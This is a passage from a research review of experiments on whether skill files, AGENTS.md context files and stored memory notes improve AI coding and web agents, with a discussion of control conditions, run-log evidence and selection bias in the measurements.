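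Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost gain by letting the agent first attempt the task without the answer and then rewrite the skills it had found. On SkillsBench, with the curated skills in the collection, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%, but Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. The method also gives the agent an extra attempt, so, as with Reflexion, an agent without skills would need a practice run too before the whole improvement could be credited to the rewritten text.

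*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills help in real-world software engineering projects. According to Liu and colleagues, it too supplies curated skills directly, so it doesn't test the search for skills, which removed most of Claude's gain.

All of these figures measure success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) score behavior separately. They work at Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, so they have an interest in the result. From about 500 public skills they generated about 1,000 tasks, each with one scoring guide for completing the goal and another for following the skill's instructions. In a task about repairing an outdated script, for example, the second guide awards 10 points for checking the user's identity with the exact command `hf auth whoami`. They report that access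 to a skill significantly changes what agents do. But an agent without the skill may lose points for not following conventions it had no way of knowing, so a difference in second-guide scores with and without the skill is evidence of changed behavior, but not necessarily of better work.

### Three studies of context files

Context files have smaller effects on success, even though an agent doesn't have to search for them. Searching was the main obstacle in Liu and colleagues' study.

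In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed a context file. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which uses real issues from popular projects that have no such files. They also had the agents write context files for both sets, using each agent's own setup command. They ran four agents once per task in each condition: one in Claude Code, two in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and one in Qwen Code.

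| Context file | Tasks | Change in success | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by an agent | 300 | −0.5 pp (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Written by an agent | 138 | −2 pp (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Committed by developers | 138 | +2.4 pp (p = 0.21) | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, but the study can't rule out a modest benefit. Each arm has 552 runs on the 138 tasks, so the margin of error could be as wide as 6 percentage points even if all the runs were independent.

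The agents read and followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with a context file also ran more tests and searched more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Most of the agent-written files contained an overview of the project, but these agents took at least as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without a file.

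Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favorable result. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time per task fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens (units of text the model writes) fell 17%. But they didn't test whether the code worked. They checked 50 of the outputs by hand, but only to confirm that these were substantial changes of the intended kind. An agent can finish sooner because it knows where to look or because it does less checking, and the time alone doesn't show which.

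*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) measured success and effort in 288 runs, with Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: no context file, the whole file in every prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no context file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the reference pages. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, in the same order.

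These differences are small, but the experiment used few tasks, and most of them either always passed or always failed. Khatri estimates by simulation that the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true effect of 30 percentage points, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also reports that the effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 points for Codex, but concedes that there were too few tasks to properly support those limits. The study on its own is therefore weak evidence that context files have no effect on success.

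Its analysis of why runs failed is more useful. In attempts that missed only a few tests, Khatri found that the agents had generally built the right sort of thing but got a detail wrong. In one, the agent knew the relevant rule from reading the code but implemented the check incorrectly. A project guide wouldn't have supplied what was missing. When Khatri reran two of these tasks under all three conditions, the context file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

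Khatri also found a case in which the file changed the agent's behavior but not its success rate. The file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and the average attempt took 23% less time with the file. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact, but the warning could plausibly explain it. In another project, which had no slow tests to warn about, attempts took slightly longer with the file.

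### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. Lulla and colleagues found that agents work faster with a context file, while Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear change in how often they succeed. Both can be true, and apparently both were for opshin. The studies also measure cost differently. Gloaguen and colleagues use the total price of running the model, while Lulla and colleagues found a significant saving only in output tokens. In their runs, the model read about 60 times as many tokens as it wrote, and the median number it read rose slightly with the file.

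Who wrote the file probably matters too. All of Lulla and colleagues' files came from the projects themselves, and they kept only those that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents did better with files that developers had committed than with files that agents wrote (p = 0.038). This is one of four such tests they report, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, it matters for successor agents, whose notes mostly come from other agents. But who wrote the file can't explain the conflicting results on effort, because the developers' files also raised cost.

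A third factor is how much of the context file's information the agent could have learned anyway. The main comparisons in all three studies changed only the context file and left the README, the code and its comments in both arms. A file that repeats them gives the agent more to read but no new information, so Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what the README lacks. This may also explain the large gains in SkillsBench, because its builders looked for tasks where the skill contained something the agents lacked. A direct test would remove the existing documentation from both arms and see whether the context file then helps.

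These factors don't explain why two studies disagree about effort. Lulla and colleagues and Gloaguen and colleagues both tested developer-written files in Codex, using the closely related models GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2, respectively. Lulla and colleagues found that average output fell by 20%, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that the model's reasoning, which is normally part of its output, grew by 20%. Lulla and colleagues used smaller tasks, with at most 100 changed lines, whereas the changes in the other study averaged 119 lines and ran to nearly 2,000. The files may save time on quick fixes and encourage extra checking on larger jobs, but we can't tell from two studies that used different tasks and files.

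Khatri proposes two other explanations, but neither works very well. The first is that the studies used different families of agent, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. Difficulty does vary by agent. In Khatri's data, 6 of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for exactly one of the two agents, so experimenters should choose tasks separately for each agent they test. But Khatri wrongly assumes that Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Claude, when they also tested Codex. The second explanation is that the efficiency gain merely reflects a larger prompt. But a larger prompt should increase the number of tokens, and Lulla and colleagues found fewer output tokens.

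Even the findings on success conflict, since *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an evaluation in which rules files improved it. Differences in what the files contain may explain this. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) notes that researchers still don't know which kinds of instruction help and which hinder. Gloaguen and colleagues removed individual categories from agent-written files and saw no change in their results, but the complete files hadn't helped either.

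## Telling the effect of the content from the effect of having any text

In SkillsBench, agents given curated skills had useful information that the other agents lacked, but they also had more text in context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the 16.6 percentage-point gain could come from the extra context, and they list the length-matched baselines the benchmark still lacks: random text, irrelevant text, and plain documentation that the agent retrieves.

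A presence effect can take several forms. Having any text loaded may make the model more careful, a numbered list may lead it to work in numbered steps, and a longer prompt may distract it from the task.

To separate the presence effect from the content effect, an experimenter adds a third arm, in which the agent loads text of the same form with other content:

P(note) − P(none) = [P(control) − P(none)] + [P(note) − P(control)]

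The first bracket is the presence effect and the second is the content effect. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,979 algorithmic and data-processing tasks in this way. With three skills found by keyword search, the model solved a net 77 fewer tasks than with none. With three irrelevant skills of the same length, it solved a net 57 fewer. The presence effect was therefore −2.9 pp and the content effect −1.0 pp, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the irrelevant-skills arm, an experimenter might have concluded that the retrieved skills contained bad advice.

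SkillsBench has some indirect evidence on this point. In the three combinations that tried self-written skills, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 pp below their no-skill level, so skill-like text doesn't help automatically. But Li and colleagues point out that some agents never found the skills they had written, and that writing them took effort away from the task. The large gain on the flood task is more persuasive, because agents wouldn't have learned which statistical distribution to use from unrelated text.

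### Five ways to alter a note

Suppose an earlier run left this (invented) note:

```
Lessons from earlier runs:
1. Start Redis with `redis-server`.
2. Run `pnpm test` and read the log.
3. Change the code only if a test still fails.
```

An experimenter could keep the heading and alter the rest in five ways:

| Control | Text under the heading |
| --- | --- |
| Empty slot | (nothing) |
| Filler | 1. %$#& ... ### 2. \*\*\* $$$ ... and so on, to the same length |
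| Shuffled steps | 1. Change the code only if a test still fails. 2. Run `pnpm test` and read the log. 3. Start Redis with `redis-server`. |
| Unrelated task | 1. Convert all dates to ISO format. 2. Check the time zone in the header. 3. Drop a row only if its date is missing. |
| Corrupted detail | 1. Start Postgres with `postgres`. (Steps 2 and 3 stay the same.) |

The empty slot tests whether the heading alone is enough. If the agent does as well with the bare heading as with the full note, it didn't need the lessons. If it does worse, the text under the heading mattered, though possibly only because of its length.

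Filler of equal length controls for the effect of having any text. The experimenter has to match the number of tokens, since a line of symbols and a line of ordinary words can have very different token counts. The example that Zhao and colleagues publish replaces two long sentences with two short lines of symbols, so it doesn't control for length. A model may also react to gibberish because it looks like a damaged file.

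Shuffling a note keeps every word but breaks the order. A drop in success means the agent was using the order, but the agent may have used the note even if success doesn't drop, because it can read about Redis in line 3 and still start Redis first. This control suits records of runs better than lists of general lessons, which often have no order to break.

Notes from an unrelated task are fluent and well formatted, so they test whether any sensible-looking advice would have helped. Huang (2026) used this kind of control in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data work, and Huang paired each with a skill about setting up office supplies that was within 1% of its length in tokens. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks and passed 67.5% with the real skills, 66.9% with the office-supply skills and 68.3% with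 none, so there was no detectable effect from having a skill or from its content.

Huang describes the office-supply text as "a control, not a harmless placebo", because a model may try to follow unrelated instructions. If an agent does worse with the control note about dates than with no note, harm from the control accounts for some of the gap between it and the real note. The experiment still needs its "without" arm to detect this harm.

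Corrupting a detail is the most direct test, because an agent that follows the altered note will take a particular action, in this case starting Postgres. The error has to be plausible, though. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite its memory every night from a transcript of the day's conversations, and corrupted up to 40% of the messages before each rewrite. Plausible wrong details at the 40% rate lowered the agent's recall by 17 ± 5 percentage points. Passages and words from *Moby-Dick*, at the same rate, changed it by 0 ± 2 points. In the one *Moby-Dick* run that Zou inspected, the memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted and nothing from the novel. Zou altered the source of the notes and not the finished notes, but the same pattern probably holds for finished notes, so an agent may discard obvious damage and still act on a believable error.

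This is a problem for the "corrupt" condition in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Their published example inserts visible tags such as "[CORRUPTED_561]" and leaves most of the advice readable, so a model could easily ignore the tags and follow the rest.

Experimenters can also delete one fact and leave everything else unchanged. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports such a test on agents that kept memory files over 30 hours in a simulated world. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, but an agent can make more by throwing a rock hard enough. After the experimenters erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Its scores on three other goals didn't change. With five runs per goal in each condition, the test could miss small changes in those scores. But the average fell to exactly the number of towers that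 the initial blocks allow, which is good evidence that deleting the technique caused the drop.

The opposite approach is to keep the content and change the form. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes four rewrites of each SkillsBench skill, for example as abstract principles or a checklist, with an audit to confirm that each rewrite keeps the essential content. The rewrites can still differ in length, order and emphasis, so a difference in results wouldn't show which aspect of form caused it.

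### Which results support which conclusion

No single control is enough, because each changes more than one thing. The pattern across several arms is more informative:

| Pattern of success rates | Likely conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| The note beats no note, but the empty slot, filler and unrelated note don't | The content helps |
| The note, filler and unrelated note all beat no note by about the same amount | The presence of text helps, whatever its content |
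| The note matches no note, but the unrelated note does worse | Extra text has a cost, which the note's content offsets |
| The shuffled note matches the original, and both beat the unrelated note | The agent uses the facts but doesn't need their order |
| The note with a plausible error does worse than no note or an unrelated note | The agent acts on the note |
| All arms do equally well | The note has no detectable effect on success, though it may affect behavior |

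### Run records and lessons in four agent frameworks

Zhao and colleagues applied such controls to four agent frameworks, with 13 models and nine test environments that cover factual questions, mathematics, simulated housework and websites. The frameworks store different things:

- ExpeL supplies lessons from its training tasks and records of similar successful runs.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a memory of heuristics, templates and code fragments after every task. It also retrieves the three most similar earlier problems with their answers.
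- ReasoningBank supplies only lessons of one to five sentences, three for each task.
- G-Memory gives a team of agents shared lessons and shared run records.

The experimenters emptied, shuffled or replaced the raw experience. They emptied, corrupted or replaced the condensed experience, or put filler in its place. They also removed each kind completely.

Agents depended heavily on raw run records. On most tasks, success fell substantially when these records were missing, empty or from unrelated tasks. Altering the lessons usually made little difference. For example, G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of ALFWorld's 134 household tasks with its memory intact. Success fell to 47.8% (41 fewer tasks) when its reference run records came from unrelated tasks, and to 77.6% (one fewer) when symbols replaced its lessons. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in records that the agents had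 collected themselves also lowered success, from 75.4% to 47.0%.

One possible explanation is that detailed run records overshadow the lessons. Zhao and colleagues could test this with ReasoningBank, because its agents have only lessons. They ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four parts of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four parts, but corrupting them, replacing them with generic statements or filling the space with symbols made little difference, and sometimes raised success slightly. We would expect this pattern from a presence effect, and they found similar insensitivity to content with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

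ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons as it works, which complicates the comparison. Unless the experimenters froze the store, agents in different arms may have built up different sets of lessons during the test.

In ExpeL, six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters were all much more sensitive to changes in raw experience than to changes in lessons, though the larger models solved more tasks. Each model wrote its own lessons, and a larger model should write better ones, so Zhao and colleagues infer that poor lessons can't fully explain this difference. But a larger model also needs lessons less, which could cancel out the effect of better lessons.

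### Which part of the prompt the model responds to

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output. They used an approximation to integrated gradients, a method for attributing a model's output to parts of its input. In simplified form, the score for a segment S of the prompt is:

score(S) = average of ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖ over the tokens i in S

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model, and L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the output a low probability. A high score means that a small change to the segment's representation would noticeably alter the probability of the output.

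With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, the lessons had low scores in every layer, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. The stored run records had moderate scores. In the later layers, the record of the current run had by far the highest score.

These scores fit the replacement results, but they are weaker evidence. The experimenters computed them only for the agent's final action. By then the agent has a long record of its current run to work from, and advice about how to begin would have had its effect many steps earlier. The scores also measure sensitivity to tiny changes in a text, not how much the agent would lose without that text.

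### Questions where neither kind of experience matters

On some question-answering tasks, altering the run records made as little difference as altering the lessons. Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, which both require combining several facts. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference:

| Stored experience | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
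| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Run records emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Run records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Run records replaced | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons replaced | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons turned into filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the larger model scored 62 with its experience unaltered and 63 to 65 with each alteration. On Musique, all seven alterations lowered the larger model's score but six raised the smaller model's, an inconsistency that looks like noise.

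Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the models' existing knowledge, which leaves little for stored experience to add. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models still got between 35% and 66% of the questions wrong. A simpler explanation is that records of answering other questions rarely contain the facts needed for a new one. The experiment also had no arm without stored experience, so it can't show whether having some text helped.

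### Runs that fail only with the notes

To find out how lessons do harm, Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks on which ReasoningBank succeeded without its lessons and failed with them. They sorted these failures into three classes:

- **Distraction from the goal.** The agent pursues what the lesson suggests instead of what the user asked. One user wanted to know the refund for a canceled order, including shipping. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible, so the agent read a total off the list and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the right order and reported the correct $365.42.
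- **Reliance on wrong assumptions.** The agent expects the page to work as the lesson describes. Asked to find chargers made by Anker, it typed a search but never submitted it. It then followed a lesson about incomplete search results and told the user that there were none. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter and found them.
- **Premature conclusions.** The agent stops checking too early. Asked for the most recent order being processed, it gave the newest order, although its status was "Canceled". Without the lessons, it went on to the next order, which was still pending.

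The mix of failures varied by model. The ranges below cover the four parts of WebArena:

| Model | Distraction | Wrong assumptions | Premature conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

Distraction was much more common in the Qwen models, but the samples appear to be small. Gemini's percentages on the map tasks, for example, match 3, 5 and 8 failures out of 16.

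Some of these failures may also be due to chance, since two runs often differ even when the notes are the same. To estimate how many failures the lessons caused, the experimenters would need to repeat each run with the same notes and count how often the result changes. They would also need to count the opposite cases, where the agent succeeded only with the lessons.

### What an unchanged success rate can hide

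Zhao and colleagues set out to measure changes in behavior, but their replacement experiments mostly report how often the agent succeeds. In their refund example, the agent's reasoning cites "Memory Item 3" as its reason for not opening the order, so it had read the lesson and was following it. If lessons help about as many runs as they hurt, average success will stay the same even though their content is changing what the agent does.

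Huang found a similar case. A task called for filling in missing ages with the median, while the skill recommended copying the previous value forward. With that part of the skill in the prompt, the output followed it and failed. Across all tasks, the real skill turned 26 of the control's failures into passes and 23 of its passes into failures. Some of those changes are surely due to chance, but a net difference of three could hide quite a few real effects in both directions.

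A better experiment would also record actions. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes a design for web agents that compares a helpful memory, a plausible but wrong one, and one from a different task on the same website. The design tracks whether the memory changes the agent's action, whether the change persists, and whether the agent recovers from a harmful change. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with stored experience stop checking their work. When the documentation spelled everything out, agents without experience almost always succeeded, so success rates could not show how much experience helped or how much outdated experience hurt compared with having none.

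Some lessons are also so vague that altering them makes little difference. One lesson in Zhao and colleagues' example is to refine the search if the results are wrong, which a capable model would do anyway. Replacing it with "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" removes almost no useful guidance. Zhao and colleagues count vague lessons among the causes of low sensitivity.

Short texts can have large effects when they contain something the model can't guess. Sha and colleagues built 260 small tasks around arbitrary conventions, such as an invented checksum. Four models solved none of the tasks they attempted when given no skill or an irrelevant skill of equal length, but solved 72% to 100% when given the skill that explained the convention. On 18 tasks based on real skills from their library, the scores were 0% without the right skill and 61% to 78% with it. The models had to answer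 in a single attempt, and the 18 tasks only asked them to report values written in the skill. This is much simpler than changing how an agent works over many steps, but the results show that models can use condensed text.

The difference between run records and lessons may depend more on how specific they are than on whether they are raw or condensed. Run records also demonstrate how to act, and a bad demonstration can do harm. In Zhao and colleagues' example of an irrelevant record, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". A successor that copied this would do worse than one with no example, so some of the sensitivity to raw experience may reflect harm done by the replacement record. A fairer test would use a competent record from an unrelated task and compare it with a lesson containing the same specific facts as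 the original record.

Small samples limit what any of these results can rule out. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its lessons intact and 47% to 56% with them altered, which Zhao and colleagues treat as little change. But if two arms disagree on 20 of 100 questions, the 95% margin on the difference is:

1.96 × √20 / 100 ≈ 0.088

An effect of 5 pp could easily go unnoticed. Huang's larger experiment put the content effect between −2.2 and +3.4 pp, and Huang concedes that it can't exclude effects of 1 to 3 pp. At the same rate of disagreement, an experimenter would need about 850 questions to reduce the margin of error to 3 pp.

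## Checking whether the successor opened and used what it was given

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent frameworks put the stored text directly into the prompt. A successor with skill files or topic files has to open them itself, so if a file has no effect, an experimenter needs the run log to tell whether the file was useless or the successor never read it.

### What a log can show

If the Redis advice were in a skill folder with a script, the log might contain any of these events:

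| Event | Evidence in the log | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent found the skill | Its name appears in a search result or directory listing | Whether the agent read it |
| The agent opened it | A command to read or load it succeeded and returned the text | Whether the agent followed it |
| The agent called the script | The harness executed it and returned the output | Whether the output affected the rest of the run |

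*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and screening studies. It counts a skill as opened only if the agent successfully read or loaded it. When a prompt encouraged Qwen3.8 Max to use skills in Claude Code, the model requested skills that didn't exist in 60 of 154 runs. In one run it requested "acute_medical_calculator", received an "unknown skill" error, and answered without looking further. A script that counted every request as a use would have included all 60 runs, but in 56 of them the model never opened the real skill.

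It is harder to tell from a log whether the agent followed a skill, because an agent may do what the skill recommends without having read it. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on 177 tasks for opening the relevant skill and for carrying out its steps, excluding any step that a strong model took without seeing the skill. Even so, its averages imply that DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code met about a third of the requirements in runs where it never opened the skill. Behavior that matches a skill is therefore evidence of use only if it is more common with the skill than without it.

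Studies also measure use in different units. *SkillAny* (2026) reports that a web agent called skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website. These figures can't be compared with the share of runs in which an agent called a skill. If an agent calls one skill in every 20-step run, its invocation rate is 100% by run and 5% by step.

### How often agents open their skills

Han and colleagues found that agents opened the relevant skill in 32% to 97% of runs across eight models and two harnesses. Li and colleagues found a range of 58% to 99% in 15 of the SkillsBench combinations. The rate depends on the harness as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex.

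A rate of 32% over many tasks could mean that the agent always opens the skill on about a third of the tasks, or that it does so about a third of the time on every task. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to distinguish these by repeating identical trials, 20,400 in all. They first require Claude Code to open each test skill in 60 out of 60 runs. A skill with a true opening rate of 95% would pass less than 5% of the time, so the agent very probably opens a passing skill reliably. They then change the skill's description, the number of other skills or the wording of the task, and see whether the rate falls. With 10 runs per condition, they will detect only large changes.

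Lee and colleagues also plan to test whether a skill can change the agent's behavior without being opened. They will give the agent a coding task that doesn't ask it to run the project's tests, either with a skill about running tests available or with no skills. They will then count how often it runs the tests, whether or not it opens the skill.

Hua and colleagues measured how much agents lose by not opening or applying a skill. They ran 154 tasks under four conditions:

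- With no skill.
- Unprompted, with the skill's name and description in context and the choice left to the agent.
- Prompted, with general encouragement to use skills.
- Supported, with an order to read this particular skill and apply it. The order gave away neither the answer nor any medical knowledge.

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 18.9% | 19.8% | 19.4% |
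| Unprompted | 26.5% | 50.3% | 38.4% |
| Prompted | 37.1% | 56.2% | 46.7% |
| Supported | 83.1% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

Unprompted agents opened the skill in 12.5% of runs in Claude Code and 65.4% in Codex, which probably explains most of the difference between the harnesses in that row. General encouragement closed less than a fifth of the gap between unprompted and supported use.

The gap of 43.9 percentage points doesn't describe medical tasks in general, because the experimenters included 113 of the 154 tasks only after an agent had failed them unprompted and passed them with support. The contrast between harnesses is more informative, because the two performed almost equally both without a skill and with full support. An experimenter who tested this library only in Claude Code and didn't check the logs would have concluded that it was nearly worthless.

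### Opening a skill without gaining from it

In runs where the agent opened the skill both unprompted and with support, accuracy was higher with support, rising from 69% to 85% in Claude Code and from 64% to 84% in Codex. The order to apply the skill therefore seems to have helped beyond getting the agent to open the file.

In one log, the model Atria read a skill file but did not follow it. The task was to calculate a "delta gap" from a patient's sodium (130), chloride (96) and bicarbonate (12). The skill defines the delta gap as the anion gap minus 12. The anion gap is 130 − (96 + 12) = 22, so the answer is 10. Atria called the rule "unambiguous", then answered −2 using a different definition it had memorized. A count of opened files would have recorded this override as a use. With the supporting instructions, the same model answered 10.

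An agent can also open a skill every time and do worse. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents either a library of math skills or one of general procedures. Kimi-K2.6, in a harness called ZeroClaw, opened the main math skill on every attempt at GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell. ZeroClaw's instructions required the agent to read that skill, which makes the 100% rate less impressive, and a math library isn't an obvious help with chemistry or biology. Still, accuracy rose in only 2 of the 16 comparisons across models, harnesses, benchmarks and libraries.

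### What an average over all runs hides

An average over all runs includes runs in which the agent didn't use the stored text, so it understates the effect of using it.

Comparing runs that used a skill with runs that didn't is an even worse guide, because agents don't decide at random when to look something up. Cho and Park (2026) show in *Skill Following* how misleading this comparison can be. They ran 17 models on Python and math problems, once with and once without a tool for searching a small skill library, with otherwise identical prompts. The library held nine coding skills, such as how to set up a binary search, or eight math skills. An agent could search up to three times, and each search added the full text of the three best matches to its context.

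They calculate three quantities:

retrieval lift = (pass rate on retrieved tasks) − (pass rate on skipped tasks)

same-task effect = (b − c) / n

overall effect = (B − C) / N

The retrieval lift uses only the runs with the search tool. A retrieved task is one on which the agent searched and received at least one skill. Of the n retrieved tasks, b were rescued (failed without the tool but passed with it) and c were broken (passed without it but failed with it). B, C and N are the same counts for all tasks. Cho and Park call the same-task effect the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect (RAE).

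In an invented example with 80 tasks, the agent retrieves a skill on 40 and retrieves nothing on the other 40. On the first 40, it passes 36 tasks without skills and 32 with them, because the skills turn one failure into a pass and five passes into failures. On the other 40, it passes 20 whether or not skills are available.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval lift | 32/40 − 20/40 | +30 pp |
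| Same-task effect | (1 − 5)/40 | −10 pp |
| Overall effect | (1 − 5)/80 | −5 pp |

The skills appear to help a great deal because the agent happened to search on the easier tasks. Without any skills, it would have passed 90% of those and 50% of the rest. This 40 pp difference is the selection gap, and it accounts for the reversal:

retrieval lift = selection gap + same-task effect − effect on skipped tasks

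which here is 40 − 10 − 0 = 30. The overall effect has the right sign but is only half as large as the same-task effect, because half the tasks involved no retrieval.

### Reversals in real models

On MBPP+, a version of the MBPP Python problems with more tests, the retrieval lift and the same-task effect had opposite signs in 14 of 39 comparisons (13 models on three samples of 80 problems). Some of these differences were tiny and could be noise. Four of the larger reversals, including two from other benchmarks, were:

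| Model and problems | Retrieval lift | Same-task effect | Rescued and broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+ | +31.6 pp | −9.1 pp | 3 and 10, of 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MBPP+ | +6.2 pp | −15.6 pp | 2 and 12, of 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Math500 | +14.2 pp | −39.4 pp | 3 and 42, of 99 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 pp | +15.5 pp | 13 and 2, of 71 |

DeepSeek's reversal is the most dramatic MBPP+ result in the table and also the weakest. DeepSeek retrieved skills on 77 of the 80 problems, so its lift depends on the three it skipped. The reported +31.6 fits 50 passes out of 77 against one out of three. If one more skipped problem had passed, the lift would have been −1.7. (Elsewhere the paper reports that DeepSeek retrieved skills on all 80, which would leave no skipped problems to compare.) The same-task effect isn't clearly different from zero either (p = 0.09). Gemini's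 reversal is more convincing, because Gemini skipped 16 problems and showed the same pattern in all three samples.

On Math500, Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill, but its accuracy was 65.8 pp lower with the search tool than without it. Llama's figures imply a drop of about 44 pp on the problems where it retrieved nothing, slightly more than on those where it retrieved a skill. Something about having the tool badly disrupted both models, so Llama's 39.4 pp drop can't be attributed to the skills.

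### Changing what the search returns

Cho and Park looked into this with five versions of the search tool, giving two of the models 240 runs with each. They tested the real skills on three samples of 80 problems, and each of the other versions on a single sample of 80, three times over. All the figures are changes from having no tool, in percentage points:

| What the search returned | DeepSeek, same-task | DeepSeek, overall | Gemini, same-task | Gemini, overall |
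| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The real skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Nothing | undefined | −10.0 | undefined | −15.4 |
| Filler text | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Corrupted skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

DeepSeek still lost 10.0 percentage points and Gemini 15.4 when the tool returned nothing, so most of the harm seems to come from having or using the tool. Corrupted skills hurt DeepSeek less than the real ones did, but small differences from the first row mean little because the problems weren't all the same.

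They also had GPT-5.5 label the 85 runs in which DeepSeek or Gemini retrieved a skill and then failed a problem it had solved without the tool. In 58, the answer showed no clear sign of the skill. In 10 the model used the skill appropriately, in 8 it misapplied it, in 8 it got the output format wrong, and one was unclear. When people relabeled 50 of these runs, their majority label matched GPT-5.5's in only 22 of 42 cases. Agreement was much higher (41 of 49) on the simpler question of whether the answer engaged with the skill at all.

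If most of the broken answers contain no trace of a skill, bad advice probably didn't break them. Some will have broken by chance, since each problem had one run per condition at a temperature of 0.7. But chance alone should produce about as many rescues as breaks, and DeepSeek had 8 rescues and 45 breaks. The labels therefore also suggest that the tool or the act of searching caused the breaks, although text can influence an answer without leaving a visible trace.

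### Selecting runs by what happened in them

The same-task effect removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but it may still be confounded. The agent decides whether to retrieve a skill after the run has begun, and that decision may depend on how the run is going. Cho and Park at one point call the effect "unconfounded", which is too strong, as they concede in their section on limitations.

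Suppose that half of an agent's runs on any task start well and pass 90% of the time, while the other half start badly and pass 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Suppose also that the agent searches for a skill only after a bad start, and that the skills have no effect. The runs with retrieval then pass 30% of the time, while the matching runs without the tool include both good and bad starts and pass 60% of the time. The measured same-task effect is therefore −30 pp, even though the true effect is zero. On the skipped tasks it is +30 pp, because the runs that skip retrieval all started well.

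The experiments used the same random seed in both arms, but this doesn't remove the selection bias, because a different prompt leads to a different run. The size of the bias depends on how often the agent retrieves. DeepSeek searched on nearly every problem, so almost no selection was possible, and its same-task and overall effects are practically equal. The bias could also be small in these experiments because the agent searches before giving its only answer. It could be severe in a coding task of a hundred steps, where agents may well look for help once they are stuck.

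### Repeated runs and randomized retrieval

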